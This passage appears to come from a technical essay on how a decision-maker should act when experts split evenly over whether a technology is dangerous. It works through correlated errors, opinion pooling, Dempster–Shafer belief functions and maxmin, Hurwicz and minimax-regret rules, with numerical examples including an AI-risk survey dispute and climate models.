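Their model can be applied to the ten experts. Suppose that all ten rely on one set of safety tests, which points the right way 90% of the time, and that each expert raises the alarm with probability 0.9 when the tests point to danger and 0.4 when they point to safety. A tie then has a probability of about 0.15% if the tests point to danger and 20% if they point to safety, as before. But the tests themselves may mislead, so the probability of a tie is

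- 0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, if the technology is dangerous;
- 0.1 × 0.15% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 18%, if it is safe.

The likelihood ratio is now 0.12 instead of 0.007, and for the reluctant experts it is 8.4 instead of 135. No vote based on these tests, not even a unanimous one by ten thousand experts, can have a ratio above 9 or below 1/9, because the tests themselves provide no stronger evidence than that.

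The strength of such dependence is hard to measure among human experts on a new technology, but researchers have measured it among language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine models that judged the same thousand items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the nine together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human experts may be more or less varied than language models. If their errors had the same correlation, ten experts would also count as only about 2.2 independent ones, and a rough adjustment would change the ratios of 0.007 and 135 to about 0.3 and 3.

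If experts within each camp relied on one another to the same degree, the likelihood ratio of a tied vote moves towards 1. If only one camp took its view from a single teacher, the tie favours the other camp, so a decision-maker has to check each camp separately for who relied on whom.

### Knowing the count but not the error rates

For a technology that has never caused a disaster, the decision-maker usually knows how the vote split but little about the experts' error rates. She could assign probabilities to the rates. If she thinks the experts are as likely to have rates of 0.9 and 0.4 as 0.6 and 0.1, a tie is equally probable whether the technology is dangerous or safe, and the ratio is again 1. But she may have no more reason to think the two pairs of rates equally likely than to think the two camps equally likely to be right.

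Researchers on robust aggregation look for a rule that does tolerably well whatever the rates are. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, study a decision-maker who sees only how many experts chose each of two answers. The experts receive private signals that are independent once the truth is fixed. Each expert tends to give the answer her signal favours, but sometimes gives the other, most often when the signal is weak. The decision-maker scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. The decision-maker's regret is how far her expected score falls below that of someone who sees the same count and also knows how the experts' answers relate to the truth. She wants the rule that minimises her largest possible regret.

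Huang and colleagues prove that if the experts are erratic enough, the best rule is to follow the majority and toss a fair coin when the vote is tied. How erratic they must be depends on the size of the panel. With one or two experts, the result holds for any amount of randomness, but with larger panels of almost perfectly rational experts, a more complicated rule can do better.

The two panels above show why flipping a coin helps. Suppose danger and safety were equally likely before the vote. After a tie, someone who knew the rates would be more than 99% sure of the answer, "safe" for the first panel and "dangerous" for the second, and would expect to score about 0.985. A decision-maker who does not know which panel she has and always answers "safe" has no regret with the first panel but a regret of about 1.97 with the second. Always answering "dangerous" swaps the two regrets. If she flips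 a coin, her expected score is 0, so her regret is about 0.985 with either panel, half the worst case of a fixed answer.

The experiments in the same paper do not test this advice, since they used odd numbers of experts to avoid ties. The proof also assumes that the experts are independent and, more importantly for a dangerous technology, that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that proceeding gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 19 if it is dangerous. With the panel that is quick to raise the alarm, holding back after a tie gives up an expected 0.85. With the panel that is slow to raise it, proceeding loses an expected 18.9. To make her expected regret the same in both cases, the decision-maker would have to proceed with a probability of about 4%. Randomising is then nearly the same as holding back, and few officials would want to publicly defend a 4% chance of proceeding.

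A decision-maker may instead know each source's error rates but not how the sources depend on one another. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) shows that when there are two possible states and two possible acts, the rule with the best guaranteed payoff is to use the single best source and ignore the rest. In the paper's example, a treatment is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu, and the two diseases are equally common. Coughing is more common with Covid and fever with flu, but nobody has studied the symptoms together. Treating everyone who coughs guarantees an average of 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone without a fever guarantees 6.5. No rule that combines the symptoms guarantees more than 8.5, so doctors should go by the cough and treat a patient who has both symptoms, even though her fever suggests flu.

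When experts are equally credible, there is no best one to follow. De Oliveira and colleagues cite a result by Itai Arieli and others that with symmetric sources, following one chosen at random is optimal, both by the same worst-case standard and by regret. On a panel split 5–5, this amounts to tossing a coin. On a panel split 9–1, it means siding with the lone dissenter a tenth of the time. That is the drawback of guarding against the possibility that the nine all rely on the same evidence and should count as one.

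Any rule is also limited in what it can guarantee. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) includes a case with two experts, one who knows the answer and one who is practically guessing, where the decision-maker cannot tell which is which. The experts disagree about half the time, and when they do, any rule for choosing between them is right only half the time. She therefore gets about a quarter of her decisions wrong, all of which she would have got right if she had known whom to follow. Asking more experts may not help. Suppose ten experts split 5–5 and she does not know whether they are alarmist or reluctant to call a technology dangerous. If ten more experts of the same kind also split 5–5, she is as uncertain about the danger as before. She could learn which side the tie favours from a record of how the first ten judged technologies that later proved safe or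 dangerous.

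## Theory: merging the experts' probabilities into one

If the experts state probabilities instead of verdicts, a decision-maker can try to merge them into one figure, which statisticians call opinion pooling, and compare it with her threshold. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, found so many competing methods that they needed a taxonomy to organize them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single method suits every case. The choice matters a great deal in an even split, because two respectable methods can lead to opposite decisions from the same ten figures.

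### Two averages, two decisions

Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean. If p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to 1, then

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

In the running example each expert has a weight of 1/10, so the result is half of 0.1% plus half of 20%, or 10.05%.

Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric mean. For a yes-or-no event the calculation is easiest in odds. If o₁ to oₙ are the experts' odds of disaster, then

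pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

The optimists' odds are 1 to 999 and the pessimists' are 1 to 4. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of (1/999 × 1/4), which is about 1 to 63, or a probability of 1.56%.

When L is 19 and the threshold is 5%, a decision-maker who uses linear pooling holds back and one who uses logarithmic pooling proceeds. They disagree whenever L is between about 9 and 63, even though both give every expert equal weight.

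The median is ambiguous here because, with the ten figures in order, the fifth is 0.1% and the sixth is 20%, and any number between them has five experts on each side. The usual choice is the midpoint, which is again 10.05%. Removing one pessimist would move the median to 0.1%, and removing one optimist instead would move it to 20%.

The two averages differ because they respond to different experts. If the optimists lowered their figure from 0.1% to one in a million, the linear pool would barely move, from 10.05% to 10.00%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.56% to 0.05%. If even one expert says zero, the logarithmic pool is zero, whatever the others say. In a linear pool of ten experts, one who says 50% keeps the result at 5% or more, even if the other nine say zero.

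*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, or linear pool. Its example is someone who knows nothing about the subject, hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and has no idea which to trust. The linear pool is 5.5% and the logarithmic pool is about 3.2%. The case for the linear pool is clearest if exactly one expert, or one camp, is right. Suppose a regulator approves 1,000 technologies like the one in the running example, and the optimists are right about half of them and the pessimists about the other half. She should expect 0.5 disasters from the first half and 100 from the second, for a total of 100.5, which matches the linear pool of 10.05%. The logarithmic pool would have led her to expect only about 16.

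Logarithmic pooling suits experts who all interpret the same evidence and whose errors are as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it. Such errors tend to cancel in the geometric mean, while one large overestimate can dominate the arithmetic mean. But these errors would normally produce some estimates in the middle. If five experts say 0.1% and five say 20%, their estimates look more like the results of two rival models, which linear pooling handles better.

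### What the axioms require

Another way to choose a method is to decide which requirements, or axioms, it should meet. Dietrich and List set out several. Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if all the experts hold the same opinions, the pooled opinions match them. Theorems from the early 1980s by János Aczél and Carl Wagner and by Kevin McConway show that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that meets both requirements.

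Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. It preserves unanimity but can violate eventwise independence. Suppose a questionnaire distinguishes two safe futures, one in which people use the technology mainly in factories and one in which they use it mainly at home. Both are worth 1 to the decision-maker.

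| | Disaster | Safe, mainly factories | Safe, mainly homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each optimist | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1% |
| Each pessimist | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Linear pool | 10.05% | 49.95% | 40% |
| Logarithmic pool | 7.0% | 49.1% | 43.9% |

No expert has changed her probability of disaster, but the logarithmic pool has risen from 1.56% to 7.0%, which is above the 5% threshold. The camps disagree strongly about where people will use the technology, so the geometric means for both safe futures are small, and rescaling gives the disaster a larger share. Whoever writes the questionnaire could therefore change the decision by adding an irrelevant question. Dietrich and List give protection against this kind of manipulation as a practical argument for eventwise independence. In their example, adding hail to the list should not change a panel's probability of snow.

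If the decision-maker pooled the odds of each outcome separately, she would get 1.6%, 48.8% and 16.3%, which add up to only 67%.

Linear pooling also has the drawback that each expert must have the same weight for every event. A regulator can't give a toxicologist more weight on poisoning and an engineer more weight on explosions, because the pooled probabilities of all possible outcomes might then not sum to 1.

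Linear pooling can also produce correlations that none of the experts believes in. Suppose the technology has two safeguards, and all ten experts think they would fail independently. The five optimists give each safeguard a 0.1% chance of failing, and the five pessimists give each a 20% chance. The linear pool for either safeguard is 10.05%, so independence would imply about a 1% chance that both fail. But the linear pool for a double failure is about 2%. Dietrich and List do not consider this a strong objection, since other pooling methods also fail to preserve independence and some of the experts' judgements of independence may be accidental. In this example the higher figure makes sense, because if one safeguard fails, the pessimists are more likely to be right, and so the other safeguard is more likely to fail as well.

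The main axiom in favour of logarithmic pooling is external Bayesianity. It requires that when all the experts receive new evidence and agree how to interpret it, pooling their probabilities and then updating gives the same result as updating each expert's probability and then pooling.

Suppose the technology passes a safety test that a harmless technology always passes and a disastrous one passes 45% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of disaster by 0.45. The logarithmic pool gives 0.71% whether the regulator pools the experts' probabilities before or after they are updated on the result. The linear pool gives 4.8% if the regulator pools first, but 5.1% if the experts update first. If L is 19, a company that already has the result could therefore win approval by withholding it until the regulator has averaged the experts' figures. Dietrich and List warn of this kind of strategic disclosure.

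However, the regulator can avoid this problem with linear pooling by adjusting the weights. Before the test, the optimists thought a pass was 99.9% likely and the pessimists thought it was 89% likely, so the pass is slight evidence for the optimists. Updating the pooled figure in effect raises the optimists' share of the weight to about 53%. If the regulator makes the same adjustment when the experts update before she pools, she gets 4.8% either way. Dietrich and List say that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the evidence. This is a good objection to fixed weights, but a weaker one if one camp is right and the regulator changes the weights as she learns which.

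Dietrich and List note that some methods more complicated than logarithmic pooling also satisfy both external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation. They add that the further axioms that exclude these methods are technical and not very compelling.

### The dispute over "dissolving" AI risk

Bates used geometric averaging in the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to argue that people worried about AI had overestimated the danger. It was an entry in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps leading to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI. The steps followed a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which all of them have to happen.

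Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. The geometric mean of the resulting odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities was about 9.7%. The fund had given 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its priorities considerably, and the essay's estimate was that low only if it used the geometric mean.

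Critics argued that using the geometric mean leads to bad betting decisions. One of them described a game with two coins in which a player wins only if both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The player's chance of winning is therefore 1% or 49%. If the two are equally likely, she will win 25% of the time and should accept a bet that pays $80 if she wins and costs her $20 if she loses. On average it earns her $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives her only a 9% chance of winning, so she would turn the bet down.

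Other critics objected to mixing different people's answers in one simulation. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each a 99% chance. Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so their arithmetic mean is 47%. If each step's figure comes from Aida or Bjorn at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because almost every simulation includes some of Aida's low numbers. But people who are optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the others for the same reason. In that case, most of the simulations use combinations of views that hardly anyone holds.

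Bates replied by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%. The choice of average therefore mattered more than mixing different respondents' answers. Mixing reduced the arithmetic mean by a factor of about 1.8, whereas switching to the geometric mean reduced the unmixed estimate by a factor of 7.5.

Bates cared more about the spread of the results than about any average. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates therefore recommended research into whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. That is sensible, but a funder who has to act before the research is finished still needs to weigh the two possibilities, and should use the arithmetic mean, as in the bet with the coins. The spread also depends on Carlsmith's chain of steps. One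 low answer makes the product low, so critics said that a model with several alternative routes to catastrophe would have given higher figures.

Defenders of the geometric mean prefer it as a default mainly because of its record on real forecasts. Some make an exception when the experts' models have mutually exclusive assumptions, and use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities instead. The exception applies to an even split if the two camps are using such models.

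### When the experts have separate evidence

Either average can lose information when the experts have different evidence. In an example from Dietrich and List, every member of a climate panel gives a 90% probability that greenhouse gases will exceed a critical level. If each member started with a much lower figure and raised it because of private evidence, the combined evidence supports more than 90%. Preserving unanimity would be a mistake here, because it would keep the group's probability at 90%.

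Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling for such cases. Suppose all the experts started with the same odds o₀, based on shared background knowledge. Expert i's private evidence then multiplied her odds by oᵢ/o₀. Someone who had all the evidence would apply each of these factors once:

pooled odds = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀).

If two experts both started at 1% and now say 20%, each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds by almost 25, and the pooled probability is 86%. If they both started at 50%, each expert's evidence has divided the odds by 4, and the pooled probability is 5.9%. Linear and logarithmic pooling give 20% in both cases.

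Multiplicative pooling violates external Bayesianity, because it counts a test result once per expert if all the experts have already updated on it. It meets a different axiom, individualwise Bayesianity, which requires the pooled probability to be the same whether one expert learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative methods meet this axiom.

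| Method | Eventwise independence | Preserves unanimity | External Bayesianity | Individualwise Bayesianity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Logarithmic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative | No | No | No | Yes |

To use multiplicative pooling in the running example, a decision-maker has to know the experts' prior probabilities and how many separate bodies of evidence they have. The next table compares ten such bodies with two, one for each camp.

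| Shared starting probability | Pooled, one body of evidence per camp | Pooled, ten bodies of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.16% |

A higher starting probability gives a lower combined one, because it implies that the optimists found stronger evidence of safety to reach 0.1% and that the pessimists found weaker evidence of danger to reach 20%. With ten bodies of evidence, raising the starting probability from 0.5% to 2% lowers the decision-maker's probability of disaster from nearly 100% to nearly zero. She could rely on such a calculation only if the panel were unusually well documented.

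Most panels have some shared and some private evidence, and even private evidence may be correlated. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model that allows for such dependence, but someone still has to estimate how strong it is. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a simpler compromise, which moves the logarithmic pool further from 50% by a factor fitted to data. This makes sense if the experts started near 50%, but it can move the probability of a rare disaster in the wrong direction. If the experts started at 0.5%, the logarithmic pool of 1.56% means that their evidence has on balance raised the probability, but the adjustment would lower it.

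The decision-maker could in principle treat the ten figures as evidence, as she can with verdicts, and ask how probable those figures would be if the technology were dangerous, and how probable if it were safe. Dietrich and List call this supra-Bayesian pooling. They consider it very natural from a Bayesian point of view, but doubt that anyone could supply the detailed model it needs or that a group could agree on one.

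### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

All these methods treat an expert's 20% as a complete statement of her opinion, though she might have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes distinguishing these cases with Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents ignorance separately from probability. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research group, published the brief in May.

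Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has a star. The Plausibility of rolling a star is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. You know that two sides are blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

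An expert's opinion about a disaster can take the same form, as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is her certainty that the disaster will happen, N is her certainty that it will not, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to 1. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. From the triplet,

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N
- probability = C / (C + N).

Different triplets can give the same probability. An expert with [0.2, 0.8, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.004, 0.995] would both say 20%, though the first thinks she knows everything relevant and the second almost nothing. Experts can also have the same Belief and very different probabilities. Lohn shows this with figures of 0.1% and 25% from two groups in a forecasting study. In the running example, an optimist might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a pessimist [0.0005, 0.002, 0.9975]. They would agree on the strength of the case for disaster and disagree only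 about the case against it. A decision-maker who knew this would ask the optimist to explain her evidence of safety rather than spend money on studying the warnings.

Lohn therefore advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The answers can be useful even to someone who never combines them mathematically.

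The theory combines two experts' triplets by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other. For example, an optimist and a pessimist who declare no ignorance could have the triplets [0.001, 0.999, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

| | Pessimist: disaster (20%) | Pessimist: no disaster (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist: disaster (0.1%) | Agreement on disaster: 0.02% | Conflict: 0.08% |
| Optimist: no disaster (99.9%) | Conflict: 19.98% | Agreement on no disaster: 79.92% |

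The conflict totals 20.06%. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, giving [0.0002, 0.7992, 0.2006], so Belief in disaster is 0.02% and Plausibility is about 20%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining figures by 1 − 0.2006 so they add up to 1 again. Belief and Plausibility are then both about 0.025%.

That is a quarter of the optimist's figure. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule is the same as multiplicative pooling from a starting point of 50%, so it treats even the pessimist's 20% as evidence of safety. When L is 1,999, the threshold for holding back is 0.05%. Both experts' figures are above it, but a decision-maker who used Dempster's rule would proceed. This might be right if the experts had separate evidence and had both started at 50%, but few people would start there for a disaster that has never happened.

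The results also depend on how much ignorance the decision-maker attributes to the experts. Lohn suggests that an analyst might consider an expert only 30% reliable, multiply C and N by 0.3, and assign the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. Alternatively, the analyst might read "20%" as 20% certainty of disaster and 80% ignorance. In the running example this gives:

| How the analyst reads the two figures | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
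|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| No ignorance | Yager | 0.02% | 20% |
| Each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 4.3% | 54% |
| Each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 4.2% | 55% |
| Everything but C is ignorance | Either | 20% | 100% |

If we assume each expert is 30% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a probability of 8.6%. As the assumed reliability approaches zero, the probability approaches 10.05%, the same as the linear pool. The analyst therefore still has to choose between averaging and multiplying, but now does so by deciding how reliable the experts are, with little evidence to base that on.

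Both rules are for independent experts. If the experts have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling of the triplets, which again gives 1.56% for two experts with no declared ignorance. He says this method has external Bayesianity, which he describes as giving the same answer whatever order the experts are combined in. That is a different property, and logarithmic pooling can lack it. For example, if a decision-maker merges two experts with equal weights and then gives a third expert the same weight as the merged opinion, whoever comes last has half the influence.

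Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always best, and he calls it an important shortcoming that the available rules can give strange and varied results. For example, suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Dempster's rule then gives a tumour 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Lohn adds that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice with, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of her claim. He uses them mainly because they communicate uncertainty better.

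Lohn describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl as a frequent critic of these measures. Citing a 1990 paper by Pearl, Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially after someone has combined conflicting evidence. In the running example, a decision-maker who took Dempster's result of 0.025% as an upper bound would exclude both experts' estimates. Still, Lohn quotes Pearl as saying that the measures offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered."

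Yager's rule at least keeps the disagreement visible. But when L is 19, Belief is far below the 5% threshold and Plausibility is far above it, so the decision-maker still needs a rule for choosing when the evidence is consistent with both answers.

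## Theory: deciding without merging the assessments

A decision-maker can also keep the two figures separate and calculate the value of each option under each one. In the running example, when L = 19, proceeding is worth 0.98 on the optimists' figure and −3 on the pessimists'. When L = 5, it is worth 0.994 and −0.2. Holding back is always worth 0. There are several rules for choosing between the options based on these values, and most do not require estimating how likely each camp is to be right.

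### The least favourable expert

As a formula, the maxmin expected utility of an act f is

V(f) = the lowest value of E_p[f] among the admitted probabilities p,

where E_p[f] is the expected value of the act if p is right. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989. The axiom that sets it apart from ordinary expected value concerns hedging. Suppose one bet pays 1 if the optimists are right and nothing otherwise, and another pays 1 if the pessimists are right and nothing otherwise. Either bet could pay nothing, but half of each pays 0.5 for certain. Someone who thinks the camps equally likely to be right and maximises expected value gains nothing by combining them. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow her to prefer the combination, because it spares her from having to know who is right.

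Under this rule she holds back at L = 5 as well as at L = 19, since −0.2 is also below 0. Unlike maximin over outcomes, the rule uses the experts' probabilities. If the pessimists lowered their estimate from 20% to 10%, proceeding at L = 5 would be worth 0.4 by their estimate, and she would go ahead. But if the pessimists stayed at 20% and the optimists lowered their estimate to one in a billion, she would still hold back, giving up a possible gain of almost 1 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2.

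The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested looking at the best case as well. With a weight α between 0 and 1 on the worst case,

V(f) = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value.

At L = 19, proceeding is worth −3α + 0.98(1 − α), so she proceeds only if α is below about 0.25. At L = 5, the threshold rises to about 0.83. The experts cannot tell her what α should be, because it describes her attitude rather than the technology.

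In this example, α acts as the pessimists' weight in a linear pool, so α = 0.5 gives the same decision as a plain average. The two methods differ when the worst cases of different options come from different experts. Some acts, such as building shelters, help only if the pessimists are right. Their worst case comes from the optimists, so α is the weight on the optimists' figure.

*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) describes a more general rule as a game between two selves, Optimism and Pessimism. Optimism chooses a set of weightings of the experts, aiming to make the act look good, and Pessimism then chooses the weighting in that set that makes the act look worst. The Hurwicz mixture is the special case in which Optimism can give a share 1 − α of the weight to any expert and Pessimism can give the rest to any other.

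### Regret and partial deployment

A decision-maker can also evaluate the experts' probabilities using minimax regret, the rule under which a coin toss was the best choice after some tied votes. For each expert's probability, an act's regret is how much worse it is expected to do than the best act available.

| | Regret if 0.1% is right | Regret if 20% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
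| L = 19, proceed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| L = 19, hold back | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| L = 5, proceed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L = 5, hold back | 0.994 | 0 | 0.994 |

She holds back at L = 19 and proceeds at L = 5, where a follower of maxmin would hold back. With two options and two figures, she proceeds under this rule whenever the gain the optimists expect is larger than the loss the pessimists expect. The equally weighted average is positive under the same condition, so she switches at the same value of L as someone who uses a linear pool, about 8.95. Unlike that person, she doesn't have to assume that the camps are equally likely to be right.

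The result depends on what she compares her choice with. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) compares it with the best act in hindsight, once she knows whether the disaster happened. The expected regret is then p × L for proceeding and 1 − p for holding back. At L = 5, the largest expected regret is 1.0 for proceeding and 0.999 for holding back, so she would hold back, but only by a margin of 0.001.

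Many technologies can go to some regions or patients and not to others. If she deploys a share s, and both the benefit and the loss shrink in proportion, her regret at L = 19 is 0.98 × (1 − s) if the optimists are right and 3 × s if the pessimists are. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

s = 0.98 / (0.98 + 3) ≈ 0.25.

She deploys about a quarter, and her largest regret falls from 0.98 to 0.74. At L = 5 she deploys about 83%, and her largest regret is 0.17. The economist Charles Manski has long advocated this kind of diversification, and one of the lectures in his *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) applies it to the diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis. Someone who uses maxmin or a linear pool would not split like this. At L = 5, for example, any deployment lowers the worst case below 0, so a follower of maxmin deploys nothing.

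Diversification makes sense for a drug with side effects, because treating a quarter of the patients exposes only a quarter of them, but not for an engineered organism that could escape from one site and spread everywhere. If a quarter-scale launch carried the same chance of the same disaster as a full launch, the pessimists would value it at −3.6, compared with −3 for a full launch, and the optimists at 0.23, compared with 0.98. Both camps would prefer a full launch to a partial one, so the choice would again be between a full launch and none.

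More strangely, an option nobody chooses can change the decision under the regret rule. Suppose that at L = 5 the options also include an emergency protection programme, worth −5 if the optimists are right and 2 if the pessimists are. The best act on the pessimists' figure is now worth 2, so the largest regret becomes 2.2 for proceeding, 2 for holding back and 5.994 for the programme. Without the programme the decision-maker would have proceeded, but now she holds back, even though she rejects the programme. A critic can call this irrational. A defender can answer that the programme shows how much better she could have done if the pessimists are right, but then anyone who drafts the list of options has some power over the outcome.

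### Six climate models

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, applied minimax regret to a real disagreement between climate models. Several dozen groups around the world run such models, and researchers have found no single measure of past performance that ranks them. Researchers usually average the models' projections. Manski and colleagues object that equal weights have no compelling foundation, that some models share code, and that fitting past climate well does not show that a model can predict future climate. They also discount the finding that averages beat individual models, because if errors are squared, the average of several predictions must be at least as accurate as the models are on average, for any set of models.

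One study used six climate models whose estimates of warming ranged from 1.57 to 2.44 degrees Celsius per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. For each model, it calculated the path of emission cuts that would minimise the combined cost of the cuts and climate damage if that model were correct. It then calculated how much more each path would cost than the cheapest path if a different model were correct.

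| Path designed for | Warming per trillion tonnes of carbon | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| GFDL | 1.57 °C | 0.066 |
| BCC | 1.86 °C | 0.027 |
| FIO | 1.94 °C | 0.021 |
| Hadley | 2.29 °C | 0.034 |
| IPSL | 2.36 °C | 0.041 |
| MIROC | 2.44 °C | 0.049 |

The path designed for the FIO model has the smallest maximum regret. Its regret is largest if MIROC is correct, when it costs about 4% more than the best path's 0.554. A planner who prepared for the worst case would instead choose the MIROC path, and would overspend by about 17% if the GFDL model were correct. Manski and colleagues report a minimax regret of 0.017, but that is the largest regret of any path if FIO is correct. Under their own definition, it should be the largest regret of a single path across all the models, which is 0.021 for the FIO path according to their regret figures.

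The FIO path also has the lowest average regret when the six models are weighted equally, with the Hadley path a close second. So the method Manski and colleagues recommend and the one they criticise lead to the same policy here. The models' warming estimates also vary far less than the experts' estimates in the running example. The highest is about 1.5 times the lowest, compared with 200 times for the experts. Manski and colleagues note that they compared only six paths, so another might do better, and that they assumed one of the six models was right.

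A follow-up, *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), also allows for disagreement about how much less to value future costs than present ones. It points to a relatively low discount rate of 2% a year. Disagreement about discounting is partly ethical, so regret can also apply where people differ over how bad an outcome would be (L in the running example).

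### Counting the experts in each camp

Maxmin, the Hurwicz mixture and minimax regret use only the list of different figures, not the number of experts who gave each one. If nine experts said 0.1% and one said 20%, the decision would be the same as in an even split between those figures. This protects a decision-maker from counting nine people who copied one another as nine separate opinions, but it also gives a lone pessimist as much influence as five.

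Smooth ambiguity, a model that Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, takes account of the numbers. The decision-maker gives each figure a weight, then applies a curve that makes low expected values count for more than high ones. With an exponential curve, weights w₁ to wₙ and expected values v₁ to vₙ,

V(f) = −(1/a) × ln(w₁e^(−a·v₁) + … + wₙe^(−a·vₙ)).

The number a measures her aversion to ambiguity. As a approaches 0, the formula becomes an ordinary average, and as a grows without limit, it becomes maxmin. With half the weight on each camp and L = 5, proceeding is worth 0.397 at a = 0, 0.228 at a = 1 and 0.103 at a = 2. Its value reaches zero near a = 3.4, and above that she holds back. At L = 19, the value is negative even at a = 0, so she holds back at any level of aversion.

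The value 3.4 depends on measuring the benefit as 1. If she had measured it as 100, she would switch at 0.034. She can find her own a by asking herself which gambles between the two camps she would accept, as long as the gambles use the same units as the decision.

With L at 19, the rules respond to the size of the camps as follows:

| Rule | Five optimists, five pessimists | Nine optimists, one pessimist |
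|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Hold back | Hold back |
| Hurwicz mixture | Proceed if α is below 0.25 | Proceed if α is below 0.25 |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | Hold back | Hold back |
| Linear pool | Hold back | Proceed |
| Smooth ambiguity | Hold back | Proceed if a is below about 0.5 |

Smooth ambiguity requires her to say how much weight each camp deserves, which she may not know. One of the rules that Yang analyses lets her use a range of weights and judge each act by the least favourable weighting in the range. Suppose she is sure only that the pessimists deserve between 30% and 70% of the weight. At L = 5, proceeding is worth at least 0.158 across that range, so she proceeds. At L = 19, it is worth at most −0.214, so she holds back. The decision would change only if the pessimists' weight could exceed 83% in the first case or fall below 25% in the second. For many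 values of L, she therefore need not settle whether the camps are equally credible. She has to be more careful when L is near 9, because small changes in weight around 50% can then change the decision.

### Acting when the experts are not unanimous

Under the more modest unanimity rule, she relies only on what all the experts accept. Act f is better than act g if f has the higher expected value under every admitted probability. In the running example, the rule doesn't rank the acts when L is between 4 and 999, so she needs a second rule for those cases.

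*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) describes one way to complete a decision maker's preferences when experts disagree, which Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler published in 2010. The first of its two axioms, consistency, requires the decision maker to follow the experts whenever they are unanimous. The second, default to certainty, requires her to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain act unless every expert thinks the act is at least as good.

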